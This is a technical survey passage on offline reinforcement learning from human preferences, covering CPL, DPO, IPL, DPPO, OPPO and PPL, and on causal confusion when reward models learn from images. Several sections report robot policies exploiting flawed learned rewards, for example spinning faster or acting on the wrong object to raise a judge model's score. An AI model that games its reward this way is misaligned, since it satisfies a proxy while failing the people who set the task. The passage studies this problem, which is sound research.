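Shin and colleagues ran this check before testing OPRL. They replaced every reward in each D4RL dataset with zero, or with that dataset's average reward, and trained policies as usual. Neither replacement contains information about which recorded behaviour is better. The table gives average returns over three runs with advantage-weighted regression, the algorithm in OPRL's main experiments.

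| Dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1152 | 1193 | 964 | 18 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1046 | 1127 | 955 | 18 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 4096 | 3984 | 3898 | −286 |
| Traffic merging, random | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

"Medium" recordings come from a moderately good policy, and "medium-replay" recordings come from the training history of such a policy. The true reward barely mattered on these locomotion datasets but mattered a great deal in the mazes. Using constant rewards in the medium maze gave worse results than acting at random.

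With zero reward, advantage-weighted regression becomes behaviour cloning. Every return G and every value V(s) is zero, so each recorded action gets the same weight, exp(0) = 1. Cloning works well if all the recordings show the same task done well. But the maze recordings show a ball travelling to many different places, so cloning them doesn't take the ball to the goal.

In the hopper task, a constant reward above zero can do more than cloning because an episode ends when the robot falls, so staying upright longer earns more in total. This probably explains why, on hopper recordings from a random policy, setting every reward to the average led to a return of 130, compared with 29 for zero reward and 123 for the true reward.

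Such datasets can make reward learning look more successful than it is. On the hopper medium-replay data, a policy trained on OPRL's learned reward scored 98, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward. But policies scored 108 when every reward was replaced with the dataset's average, and 91 when every reward was replaced with zero.

### The survival instinct

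Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that even misleading rewards can produce good policies. They trained offline algorithms after replacing the true reward with zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, or its negative. On some hopper data, the resulting policies occasionally beat even those trained on the true reward. They also beat behaviour cloning on that data, so cloning alone cannot explain the result.

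Li and colleagues explain that a pessimistic algorithm learns to stay within the recordings, whatever the reward. It assigns low values to unfamiliar situations, so it chooses behaviour that can continue for a long time without reaching one. They call this a survival instinct, and prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the constrained problem of maximising the given reward while staying where there are data.

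One of their examples is a grid with a key worth 1 and lava worth −1. The recordings stop when the agent touches lava but continue after it reaches the key. Suppose episodes last ten steps, and the algorithm assumes a reward of −1 for every step the data do not cover. One recorded path reaches lava at step three and stops, leaving seven uncovered steps. Another reaches the key and stays there.

| Reward used for training | Path to the lava | Path to the key |
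|---|---|---|
| True | −1 − 7 = −8 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 − 7 = −7 | 0 |
| Multiplied by −1 | 1 − 7 = −6 | −1 |

The agent takes the path to the key every time, even when the training reward favours lava. The information about what is good comes from the decision to stop recording after a failure.

Li and colleagues prove that wrong rewards lead to near-optimal behaviour under three main conditions:

- The algorithm is pessimistic enough to stay within the data over the long term.
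- The recordings cover an optimal policy.
- The data have a positive bias, which means that any policy that stays within them and does well under the wrong reward also does well under the true one.

The last condition holds if all the recordings come from an optimal policy, because staying within the data then means behaving optimally. It can also hold for poor recordings if the better ones last longer, as in the grid. In these cases, useless labels may not lower the policy's score. But the bias can also make a pessimistic algorithm fail, even with the right reward, if the recordings favour behaviour the user dislikes.

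To see how common this is, the researchers trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms, on 15 locomotion datasets and 15 Meta-World tasks. Most hopper and walker datasets had a strong length bias, because a fall ended the recording. On these datasets, two algorithms with provable pessimism generally did well with wrong rewards. IQL sometimes did too, while CQL failed almost completely on the walker. All half-cheetah recordings last 1,000 steps, so survival doesn't indicate quality. Half-cheetah policies trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded behaviour or a clone of it, which was enough to do well only on the expert data.

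On the medium-replay datasets for the hopper and walker, which contain more varied behaviour, wrong rewards generally did worse than the true one. This conflicts with Shin and colleagues' result for the hopper, probably because their algorithm made poor use of the true reward. Its return of 1,046 is about 33 on the scale where an expert scores 100, while DTR reached 92 on the same data with a reward learned from people. A constant reward can therefore match the true one either because the data make rewards unnecessary or because the algorithm is too weak to benefit from them.

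More varied recordings give a pessimistic algorithm more ways to stay within the data, which allows a better policy if the reward is right but also a worse one if it is wrong. A reward fitted to a few hundred labels is always partly wrong, so label quality matters more when coverage is wide.

### Datasets that can test preference learning

A dataset can show that an algorithm learned people's preferences only if the same algorithm succeeds with the true reward and fails with wrong ones. Li and colleagues propose a score for this:

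bias = best return / (best return − lowest return from a wrong reward).

A score near 1 means that at least one wrong reward is almost worthless, so good performance requires a good reward. The score is infinite if even the worst of the wrong rewards gives the best return, as it does on the expert recordings of the hopper and walker. For Shin and colleagues' two constant rewards, the score is about 1.3 on the medium maze and 6.5 on the hopper medium-replay data. Because the score depends on the algorithm, it is worth recalculating for each new method.

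Datasets from the same benchmark can differ in how well they test learning from preferences. Li and colleagues made their Meta-World datasets with a program that does each task and noisy copies of that program, and pessimistic algorithms often succeeded on these datasets with wrong rewards. The APPO and PVO experiments used Meta-World recordings from the training history of online agents. According to the APPO paper, random or constant rewards are not enough to learn from these recordings. Success rates on them are therefore much better evidence of learning from preferences than a score on hopper recordings.

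DTR's results are harder to interpret. On the four hopper and walker datasets with a strong length bias, it beats IQL by an average of 16 points. On the other five, where Li and colleagues found that the reward matters more, its average lead is 4.5 points. They also found that the Decision Transformer, which DTR uses, was largely insensitive to the reward. Much of DTR's advantage may therefore come from making better use of the recordings, which is valuable but provides little evidence of how well it uses the labels.

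Shin and colleagues recommend testing reward learning on random recordings or recordings of many different tasks. With such data, one can also test reward learning more directly by training on the same recordings with opposite preferences. Shin and colleagues' cart-pole policies learned to spin the pole clockwise or anticlockwise depending on the preference labels. Neither a constant reward nor a tendency to stay within the data could have produced both behaviours.

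## Learning the policy directly from comparisons

A policy trained on a learned reward can exploit the reward's errors, and learning values from that reward can spread them. Direct methods train the policy itself to agree with the preference labels, without a reward model and, in most cases, without value learning. The main example for tasks with many steps is contrastive preference learning (CPL), from Hejna and colleagues.

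### From regret to a loss on the policy

CPL assumes that people judge segments by regret, as the delivery experiment of Knox and colleagues suggests. Negative regret is a sum of advantages under optimal behaviour. If + marks the preferred segment and − the rejected one, the model gives the person's answer a probability of

logistic( Σ₊ γᵗ A\*(sₜ, aₜ) − Σ₋ γᵗ A\*(sₜ, aₜ) ).

The obvious next step would be to train a network to estimate A\* from the labels. However, most functions are not the optimal advantage function of any reward, and it is impractical to restrict a large network to the ones that are. Hejna and colleagues get around this with a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which a policy earns a bonus for acting unpredictably. Such a policy maximises the expected value of

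Σ γᵗ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) − α log π(aₜ | sₜ) ],

where the temperature α sets the size of the bonus. The optimal policy for this objective satisfies

π\*(a | s) = exp( A\*(s, a) / α ), or equivalently A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s).

Suppose a task consists of one choice between two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and α = 1. The value of the state, including the bonus, is ln(e¹ + e⁰), or about 1.31. The advantages are −0.31 and −1.31, so the optimal policy chooses the actions with probabilities e^−0.31 = 0.73 and e^−1.31 = 0.27. Even the better action has a negative advantage, because always choosing it would lose the bonus. With α = 0.1, the policy would choose the better action more than 99.9% of the time.

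Replacing A\* with α log π in the regret model removes the advantage function altogether. The loss for one label is

−log logistic( α Σ₊ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) − α Σ₋ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ).

Training raises the probabilities of the actions in the preferred segment relative to those in the rejected one, with the largest updates when the policy ranks the two segments wrongly. This is supervised learning on recorded segments, with no bootstrapping. It also removes the unknown constant that is a problem in reward models, because adding the same amount to the log-probability of every action would make the probabilities no longer sum to 1.

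CPL needs no planning because it assumes that the labels already reflect long-run value. Suppose that at a junction, going left gives a reward of 1 immediately, going right gives a reward of 10 after ten steps, and the clips last two steps. People who add up the rewards within a clip prefer going left. A reward model fitted to their labels can still lead to the better choice if other clips show the later reward and a planner works backwards from it. CPL would treat the same labels as information about long-run value and learn to go left. People who judge by regret prefer going right, and CPL then learns to go right without planning. CPL therefore depends more heavily on the preference model than a method that plans does.

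### What the convergence theorem assumes

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy for the person's reward, in the maximum-entropy sense, but the proof relies on strong assumptions. It requires unlimited labels that cover every pair of segments the environment allows and follow the regret model, including its random mistakes. The algorithm must also know the person's discount factor, which the researchers admit would be hard to communicate in practice, and the network must be able to represent the optimal policy.

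A simplified version of the argument shows why these premises are enough. If the learned policy correctly predicts people's choices between two segments that differ only in their last action, the ratio of its probabilities for those two actions must be the same as the optimal policy's. If this holds for every pair of actions in a state, the two policies must be identical there, because each policy's probabilities add up to 1. The argument assumes full coverage, meaning comparisons that involve every action in every state.

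They also show that, with any amount of data, the policy CPL learns is optimal for some reward. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because every policy is optimal for some reward. If we define the reward as α log π(a | s), then π is optimal even if it performs badly on the task people had in mind.

### Direct preference optimization as the one-step case

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to fine-tune language models on human preferences, is the special case of CPL in which each segment is one action and both segments start in the same state. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is a complete answer. The task ends after that action, so A\*(s, a) = r(s, a) − V\*(s). Both answers have the same V\*(s), so it cancels when we subtract one advantage from the other, leaving the ordinary Bradley–Terry model of rewards.

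DPO also discourages the policy from moving far from a reference policy μ, usually the model as it was before preference training. This replaces log π with log(π/μ) and gives the loss

−log logistic( α log [π(a₊ | s) / μ(a₊ | s)] − α log [π(a₋ | s) / μ(a₋ | s)] ).

Suppose the reference policy gives each of two answers a probability of 0.2, and a person prefers the first. Training raises the first answer's probability to 0.4 and lowers the second's to 0.1, so the ratios of trained to reference probability are 2 and 0.5. With α = 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer is 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8.

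Even when an answer is treated as a sequence of tokens, complete answers to the same prompt meet the conditions that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give for regret and partial return to agree. DPO's success with text is therefore not evidence that people judge by regret.

The two models also differ when the compared texts are incomplete. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for regret in this case, where people or programs compare intermediate reasoning steps. Hejna and colleagues add DPO's reference policy to CPL, which gives a version of DPO for segments of many steps. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* builds on that version.

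### Many policies with the same loss

With a finite dataset, CPL's loss often has many equally good solutions, and some of them favour actions that nobody recorded. Hejna and colleagues illustrate this with one state and three actions. People have compared only the first two, and each won half the time. Policies with probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both fit these labels perfectly, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the first two probabilities. The second policy usually takes the third action, for which there is no evidence. If the first action had won every comparison, the loss would keep falling as the second action's probability shrank towards zero, and no finite ratio would be the best fit.

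The same thing happens with longer segments. Suppose the discount factor and the temperature are both 1, and two policies give these summed log-probabilities to the segments in one comparison:

| | Preferred segment | Rejected segment | CPL loss | Loss with the rejected segment weighted by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | −2 | −4 | 0.127 | 0.693 |
| Second policy | −5 | −7 | 0.127 | 1.701 |

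The difference is 2 in both cases, so the CPL loss is the same. But the first policy would choose all the preferred segment's actions, in the states where they occurred, with a probability of e⁻², or 14%. The second would do so with a probability of e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, because most of its probability has gone to other actions.

CPL breaks the tie by multiplying the rejected segment's sum by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the difference becomes −2 − (−2) = 0 for the first policy and −5 − (−3.5) = −1.5 for the second, giving the losses in the last column. Training still lowers the probabilities of rejected actions, but only half as strongly as it raises those of preferred ones. When two policies fit the labels equally well, the one closer to the recorded actions now has the lower loss. In the example with three actions, the loss is 0.88 for the policy that ignores the unseen action and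 1.43 for the one that favours it.

This form of caution is much weaker than planning against the least favourable reward, because it affects only states in the preference dataset. If a robot drifts into a state that no segment contains, as in the corridor with loose cables along the wall, no term in the loss covers what it should do there, so its behaviour depends on how the network generalises. Hejna and colleagues also train the policy to copy all the recorded segments before applying the preference loss. This pretraining helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

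### Results with scripted labels

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, with the positions of the arm and objects as input. To produce suboptimal data, they trained a policy for each task until it succeeded about half the time, then recorded 2,500 episodes with extra noise in its actions. Success rates in these episodes ranged from 16% to 60%.

The segments were 64 steps long. To label them, the researchers trained an expert policy that always succeeded and used its value function to estimate each segment's regret. They made two kinds of dataset. The dense one compared every pair among 2,500 segments, for about 3.1 million comparisons. The sparse one used each of 20,000 segments once, for 10,000 comparisons. Both are large by the standards of human labelling, although a person who always answered consistently could rank 2,500 segments with roughly 25,000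 comparisons.

In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) later reran the original code on the same data. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | Recordings | CPL, dense | CPL, sparse | Rerun, dense | Rerun, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 56 | 80 | 83 | 76 | 69 |
| Button press | 16 | 25 | 30 | 25 | 26 |
| Door open | 54 | 80 | 78 | 76 | 74 |
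| Drawer open | 60 | 84 | 79 | 88 | 81 |
| Plate slide | 34 | 61 | 56 | 45 | 41 |
| Sweep into | 42 | 70 | 81 | 75 | 81 |

CPL improved on the recordings in every task, and the rerun confirmed this, though its scores for sliding a plate were clearly lower. With sparse comparisons, CPL did better on five of the six tasks than the other offline methods, which included IQL with a fitted reward and a policy that copied only the preferred segments. CPL also consistently beat cloning the recordings with the highest true reward. An online algorithm with 3.84 million extra steps of experience did not consistently do better than CPL.

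The regret labels matched CPL's assumption exactly. Hejna and colleagues expected them to help the reward-based baseline too, because a reward fitted to such labels approximates the optimal advantage, and Knox and colleagues found that this can make learning easier. The experiment doesn't test how CPL performs when the labels follow some other rule.

More comparisons per segment helped CPL on every task except sliding a plate, while IQL with a fitted reward sometimes got worse. The decline was partly because the researchers had set the length of reward training for 10,000 comparisons and kept it when they added more, so training was too short for the reward model to fit them. A practitioner with more labels would train the reward model for longer.

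The reported scores are also the highest points on the learning curves. Supervised methods such as CPL can start to overfit, so their scores depend on when training stops. The researchers found the best stopping point by running 25 test episodes after every 5,000 training steps. Over a full run, that comes to 2,500 episodes, as many as the recordings contain. Someone who has only recordings couldn't run these tests and would have to guess when to stop.

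### Three other ways to avoid a reward model

Inverse preference learning (IPL) removes the reward model but keeps the value functions. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, replace the reward at each step with the one that the value functions imply, Q(s, a) − γV(s′), as APPO and PVO later did. IPL puts the sum of these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry model, so it assumes partial return instead of regret. It repeats two updates:

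1. Adjust Q so that its implied rewards explain the labels, with a penalty on the squares of those rewards.
2. Update V from Q with the lopsided error of IQL, using both labelled and unlabelled recordings.

The policy then learns by weighted copying, as in IQL. The penalty is essential because the labels do not determine the constant term in the reward. With γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every reward raises Q by 100, and only the penalty stops Q from continuing to grow this way. Without it, IPL's score fell from 74 to 10 on the hopper medium-replay data and from 60 to 5 on the equivalent walker data.

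Hejna and Sadigh prove that, under suitable conditions, IPL converges to the same policy as fitting a reward with this penalty and then optimising it, so its advantage is simplicity. Across eight datasets with human labels, IPL averaged 79, matching the published average for Preference Transformer, which has ten times as many parameters. Hejna and Sadigh's own well-tuned reward model averaged 84. IPL varied less between training runs, but on some datasets its performance peaked early and then declined. They attribute the decline to the implied reward and the policy both changing during training.

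Direct preference-based policy optimisation (DPPO) requires neither values nor a theory of regret. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, assume only that a good policy should act more like the preferred segment than like the rejected one. They define the distance d between a policy and a segment as the average distance between the actions the policy would take and the recorded ones. The loss is

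−log logistic( λ d₋ − d₊ ).

Without λ, a policy could move away from both segments by the same amount without penalty. CPL has the same problem, and Hejna and colleagues adapted their remedy from DPPO.

The CPL and DPPO losses are more alike than their derivations suggest. In the Meta-World experiments, CPL's policy produces a central action plus fixed-size random noise, and CPL computes the log-probability of a recorded action as minus its squared distance from the central action. CPL therefore compares sums of squared distances, while DPPO compares averages of unsquared distances.

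DPPO can also use unlabelled recordings. It trains a network to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer, then uses it to label many more pairs. At first, this network could predict a strong preference between two almost identical segments, so An and colleagues added a penalty that keeps its predictions near 50% for overlapping segments from the same trajectory.

On six locomotion datasets with human labels, DPPO averaged 79, compared with 68 for Preference Transformer's reward and 83 for IQL with the true reward. On tasks where a simulated hand with 24 joints turns a pen, DPPO averaged 76, while the other two averaged 48 and 53, respectively. The researchers suspect that value learning works poorly with so many action dimensions. Staying close to the human demonstrations in the pen recordings may also explain some of the lead. However, DPPO came last in Kang and Oh's comparison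 on Meta-World replay data.

Offline preference-guided policy optimization (OPPO), from Kang and colleagues, separates how to behave from which behaviour people want. An encoder compresses each recorded trajectory into a list of numbers, called its code. A policy receives a code along with the current state and learns to reproduce the trajectory that the code came from. This part uses all the recordings and no labels. The labels serve to find an ideal code, z\*, by minimising

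max( distance(z\*, z₊) − distance(z\*, z₋) + m, 0 ),

where z₊ and z₋ are the codes of the preferred and rejected trajectories. The loss is zero once z\* is closer to the preferred code by at least the margin m. If m = 1 and the distances are 2 and 2.5, the loss is 0.5, and training moves z\* towards the preferred code and away from the other. It also adjusts the encoder, so that the codes come to reflect what people care about. After training, the policy acts with z\* as its code.

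With scripted labels on nine locomotion datasets, the policy averaged 80 when it used z\* and 65 when it used the code of the best recorded trajectory, so the search found something better than imitating a single good example. The number of labels this takes is less clear. Reducing the labels from 50,000 to 500 lowered the score on the hopper medium-replay data from 89 to 69, with wide variation between runs, but lowered it by only three points on the medium-expert data. OPPO also has a coverage problem, because z\* may be far from the code of any recorded trajectory. The policy would then receive an instruction unlike any in its training. A penalty on the length of the codes makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* also uses preferences to find a task code, and reports that giving the preference loss too little weight produced a poor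 code on a task with a walking four-legged robot.

| Method | How it scores a segment | Learns a value function? | How it uses unlabelled recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | Sum of the policy's log-probabilities | No | Not in its basic form |
| IPL | Sum of the rewards implied by Q and V | Yes | To train values and the policy |
| DPPO | Closeness of the policy's actions to the recorded ones | No | A predictor labels them |
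| OPPO | Closeness of its code to the ideal code | No | To train the encoder and the policy |

### Results with 100 or 500 human labels

All four methods have been tested on the human labels that Kim and colleagues collected for the hopper and walker. There are 100 labels for each medium-expert dataset, which includes expert recordings, and 500 for each medium-replay dataset. That is too few for basic CPL, so Hejna and colleagues followed DPPO and trained a preference predictor on the human labels, used it to label the recordings densely, and trained CPL on the predicted labels.

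| Method | Hopper, medium-expert | Hopper, medium-replay | Walker, medium-expert | Walker, medium-replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 109 | 72 | 109 | 48 |
| DPPO | 107 | 73 | 109 | 51 |
| IPL | 75 | 74 | 109 | 60 |
| OPPO | 108 | 93 | 106 | 75 |
| IQL with a fitted reward | 89 | 60 | 100 | 72 |
| Preference Transformer | 87 | 79 | 110 | 77 |

The last two rows come from the CPL experiments, and the other scores come from each method's own paper. The papers evaluate policies differently, so small differences in the table mean little. For example, IPL's scores are from the end of training, while CPL's are from the best point on the learning curve.

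CPL did very well on the medium-expert data but scored 28 points lower than Preference Transformer on the walker's medium-replay data. The gap matters because Li and colleagues' experiments with wrong rewards suggest that the medium-replay data are the better test of learning from preferences.

Hejna and colleagues suggest that the walker labels may not follow the regret model. Kim and colleagues had told them that one person supplied the labels, following rules planned in advance. This explanation is plausible, but DPPO, which does not assume regret, scored almost the same as CPL on all four datasets, including 51 on the one where CPL did badly. Hejna and colleagues tested CPL with DPPO's code and preference predictor, changing little except the policy and its loss. The cause is therefore more likely something the two methods share, such as errors in the predictor or the attempt to match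 recorded actions one step at a time. DPPO's similar scores also mean that CPL's successes here are not evidence that people judge by regret.

OPPO has the best medium-replay score for the hopper and nearly the best for the walker. Its hopper score of 93 with human labels is hard to reconcile with its score of 69 with 500 scripted labels on the same recordings. The human-labelled pairs may have been more informative, or the settings may have differed. OPPO's ability to learn from few labels therefore needs an independent test.

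### Does regret depend on who was acting?

Cho and colleagues object that CPL treats every segment as if optimal behaviour followed each action. CPL measures an action's regret as V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), while they use V\*(s) − Q^π(s, a), where π is the policy that produced the recording.

Suppose a narrow bridge on the left leads to a reward of 20 and a wide road on the right leads to one of 10. A skilled robot always crosses the bridge, but a clumsy one always falls off and gets nothing. By this definition, the skilled robot's regret is 0 on the left and 10 on the right, while the clumsy robot's is 20 on the left and 10 on the right. Labels would favour the left in the skilled robot's recordings and the right in the clumsy one's. CPL has no information about which robot made which recording, so the labels look contradictory, and it may learn to treat the bridge itself as unreliable. Cho and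 colleagues call this likelihood mismatch.

Their method, policy-labeled preference learning (PPL), records the behaviour policy of each segment. They prove that

Q\*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) = α × (the expected discounted sum of how far π differs from π\* at later steps),

where the measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two probability distributions are the same. PPL therefore adds a correction to CPL's score for each action, based on how the behaviour policy differs from the learned one over the next L steps of the segment. With L = 0 there is no correction, and PPL becomes CPL.

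Part of this disagreement is about how to define regret. Knox and colleagues define a segment's regret with Q\*, as CPL does, so a clumsy fall counts against the segment only if the clip shows it. The definition from Cho and colleagues requires the person to know how the robot would have continued after the clip. Summing this second kind of regret over a segment also counts a late mistake several times, because the value of every earlier action already includes it. Their paper has no human data showing which definition describes people's preferences better.

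On the original Meta-World datasets, the correction made almost no difference. PPL averaged 65% with dense comparisons and 63% with sparse ones, compared with 64% and 62% for the rerun of CPL. Cho and colleagues then made new datasets for the same six tasks. Some came from one policy with a success rate of about 50%, and others mixed in recordings from a policy that succeeded only 20% of the time. Averaging their results over the six tasks gives these success rates:

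| New dataset | CPL | Copying preferred segments | IQL with a fitted reward | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, dense | 51% | 58% | 63% | 68% |
| One policy, sparse | 51% | 55% | 69% | 72% |
| Mixed policies, dense | 34% | 43% | 52% | 57% |
| Mixed policies, sparse | 40% | 44% | 58% | 66% |

CPL came last on all four, behind even a policy that copied the preferred segments. On bin picking, its success rate fell from 76% in the dense rerun to 23% on the new dense data from one policy. This is the most serious evidence against CPL, because in the original results it had seemed at least as good as IQL with a fitted reward.

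Mixing policies cannot be the whole explanation, because CPL also did badly on the data from one policy. Several other things had changed. The code for the original datasets cut off recordings soon after the robot succeeded, while Cho and colleagues kept everything that followed. They also estimated regret with a value function that had not been trained on the recordings, which may have made the labels noisier. Their settings list no dropout for the new datasets, although Hejna and colleagues had found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, helped every method. The results show that CPL is sensitive to such details, but not which matters most.

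The full PPL method also requires knowing how likely the behaviour policy was to take each action, which old recordings often don't include. When this is unknown, Cho and colleagues assume that the policy was certain to take the recorded action, which reduces the correction to extra weight on the later actions in each segment. Under this assumption, performance fell only slightly on data from one policy but considerably on mixed data, the kind that motivated the method.

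### Contrasting with behaviour that nobody recorded

The λ in CPL and DPPO only makes recorded actions more attractive. *Preference-Based Policy Optimization from Sparse-Reward Offline Dataset* (Qiu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also penalises unrecorded behaviour directly. The method contrasts successful recordings with failed ones and with synthetic behaviour generated outside the range of the data. In the example with three actions, such comparisons would penalise the third action. The researchers report substantially better results than earlier methods on difficult tasks where reward is rare. However, their preferences come from success and failure instead of people's judgments, and treating everything outside the data as bad also rules out any good behaviour there.

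Other recent work extends CPL to policies whose action probabilities are hard to compute, such as diffusion policies, which start from random noise and remove it in stages until an action remains. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) replaces the log-probability in CPL's loss with the policy's error in predicting the noise added to a recorded action. A low error stands in for a high probability, so the loss favours a low error on the preferred segment and a high error on the rejected one. Success varied widely on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated manipulation tasks. Success rates for putting a tin of soup and some tomato sauce in a basket ranged from 18% to 65%, depending on the method, but no method exceeded 3.3% for putting two coffee pots on a stove.

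## Learning from images what people prefer

In most of the experiments so far, the reward model or policy received a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and the position of a drawer. A robot with a camera receives images instead, so the model must also learn, from the same few hundred labels, which parts of the image the person cared about.

### Pixels and labels

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A preference dataset with 500 labels contains at most 500 bits of information, one for each answer.

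The mismatch matters even for the simplest reward model, which multiplies each of the 12,288 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. This model's prediction for each comparison depends only on the difference between the two segments' summed images. If none of the 500 differences is a weighted sum of the others, some choice of weights fits every label, even if the labels were chosen by coin toss. A perfect fit to the training labels is therefore no evidence that the model has learned what people want.

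Learning may still be possible despite this count. In a film of a robot arm pushing a cup, nearly everything that changes depends on a few joint angles and the position of the cup. People also tend to care about only a few things. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) prove that when a linear reward depends on only k of d features, the best achievable error with n labels shrinks as (k/n) log(d/k) instead of d/n. With d = 12,288 and k = 10, the factor that sets the number of labels needed falls from 12,288 to about 71.

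But the ten features would have to be quantities such as the cup's distance from the shelf, which a network must first learn to extract from the images. Ten pixels wouldn't work, because the cup covers different pixels whenever it moves. Even with few features, if two of them always change together in the recordings, we can't tell from the labels which one people care about, however many labels we collect.

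### A feature that accompanies good behaviour

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue, and the person prefers the recording where the robot picks up the large one.

Suppose a reward model gives one weight to being large and another to being red. The table shows the predicted probability that the person prefers the large box.

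| Weight on large | Weight on red | Large red box against small blue box | Large blue box against small red box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 5% |

All three models have the same loss on every label because the recordings contain only the first kind of pair. More labels on such pairs would not distinguish the models. Details of training, and which feature is easier to compute from pixels, determine which of the three a network ends up closest to. Researchers call it causal confusion when a model relies on something that accompanies the preferred behaviour but is not the reason for the preference.

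### Accurate predictions and bad policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of this problem. It used three simulated tasks: moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. The trajectories came from skilled policies with varying amounts of random action mixed in. A script labeled every pair of 324 trajectories, giving 52,326 comparisons, far more than people would normally supply. The inputs were state features, not images.

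The researchers fitted a reward model, tested it on labels from separate trajectories, and then trained a policy on it in the simulator.

| Task | Held-out labels predicted correctly | Policy's success with learned reward | Policy's success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy a higher score than it gave the policy trained on the true reward, so policy training did not cause the poor performance.

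In the feeding task, the recorded robots nearly always approached the patient from the front. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon in that direction rather than bringing it closer to the mouth, so the policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Faster movement was associated with slightly higher reward in the recordings, so the policy got a large score by spinning much faster than any recorded arm.

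Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time. Removing irrelevant features from the reward model's input helped the reaching arm almost in proportion to the number removed, but it did not help with feeding, where the misleading feature was also one of the relevant ones. More comparisons raised the success rate in feeding from 6% with 780 to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326, but hardly helped with scratching. Larger networks did not reliably help.

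Random errors in the labels made policies much worse, even though the reward models' accuracy on held-out labels stayed high. In one comparison, reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on fewer labels.

Hiding information from the reward model hurt performance most. When the model could not observe the food, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the remaining inputs were enough to do the task but not to learn the reward from the labels. A camera can cause the same problem if the spoon or the patient's head blocks its view. In the scratching task, performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input that showed whether a proper scratch had just occurred. This could already be computed from the model's existing inputs, but the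 model had not learned to combine them.

### The same test with images

Hwang and colleagues later compared state inputs with images. In their simulated tasks, a robot had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. In each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model still ranked the segment with the larger cube higher.

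| Task | State inputs, original colours | State inputs, swapped | Images, original colours | Images, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 98% | 54% | 83% | 17% |
| Push | 100% | 99% | 100% | 61% |
| Place | 100% | 83% | 98% | 46% |
| Pull | 100% | 87% | 100% | 5% |

With images, accuracy fell much further after the swap. A score of 5% means that the model almost always preferred the cube with the right colour rather than the right size. This is a harsh test because size and colour were perfectly correlated, whereas ordinary recordings would usually contain some exceptions. But the result shows that a confusion that is mild when the inputs are states can become much worse with images.

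### Why a fixed dataset hides the error

The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy on held-out labels. If those labels come from the same recordings as the training labels, they share the same accidental associations. In the box example, a model that uses only colour would have perfect accuracy.

Tien and colleagues found the failures by running the policies, which an offline learner can't do before deployment. A cautious offline algorithm gives some protection, because it would probably keep the spoon where the recordings show it, but it gives less protection if the surroundings change. A policy that reaches for red boxes matches the good recordings, and its mistake has no consequences until someone puts a small red box next to a large blue one.

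New rollouts reveal such a failure but may not correct it. Tien and colleagues ran 50 rounds in which they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old recordings, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. The policy still performed badly, even though the reward model continued to predict the labels well.

Even a rising success rate can be misleading. *CriticHack* (2026) used rollouts to fine-tune a robot policy on scores from Robometer, a model that judges camera images against a written instruction. Success at opening a drawer rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the policy also learned to act on the wrong object. This can happen even when the model ranks attempts correctly. If it gives 0.1 to an attempt that touches nothing, 0.6 to one that moves the wrong object and 0.9 to a correct one, training can turn some attempts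 that touch nothing into correct ones and others into attempts that move the wrong object.

The researchers correct for this by editing the images to put every object the instruction doesn't mention back in its place, then scoring the attempt again. This removed the effect in both of their tasks and on a physical robot. The method needs no labels, and attempts by the initial policy are enough to predict the problem before training. However, it requires a way to re-render the scene, and it addresses confusion about objects, not about speed or viewing angle.

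### Comparisons and reasons that separate features

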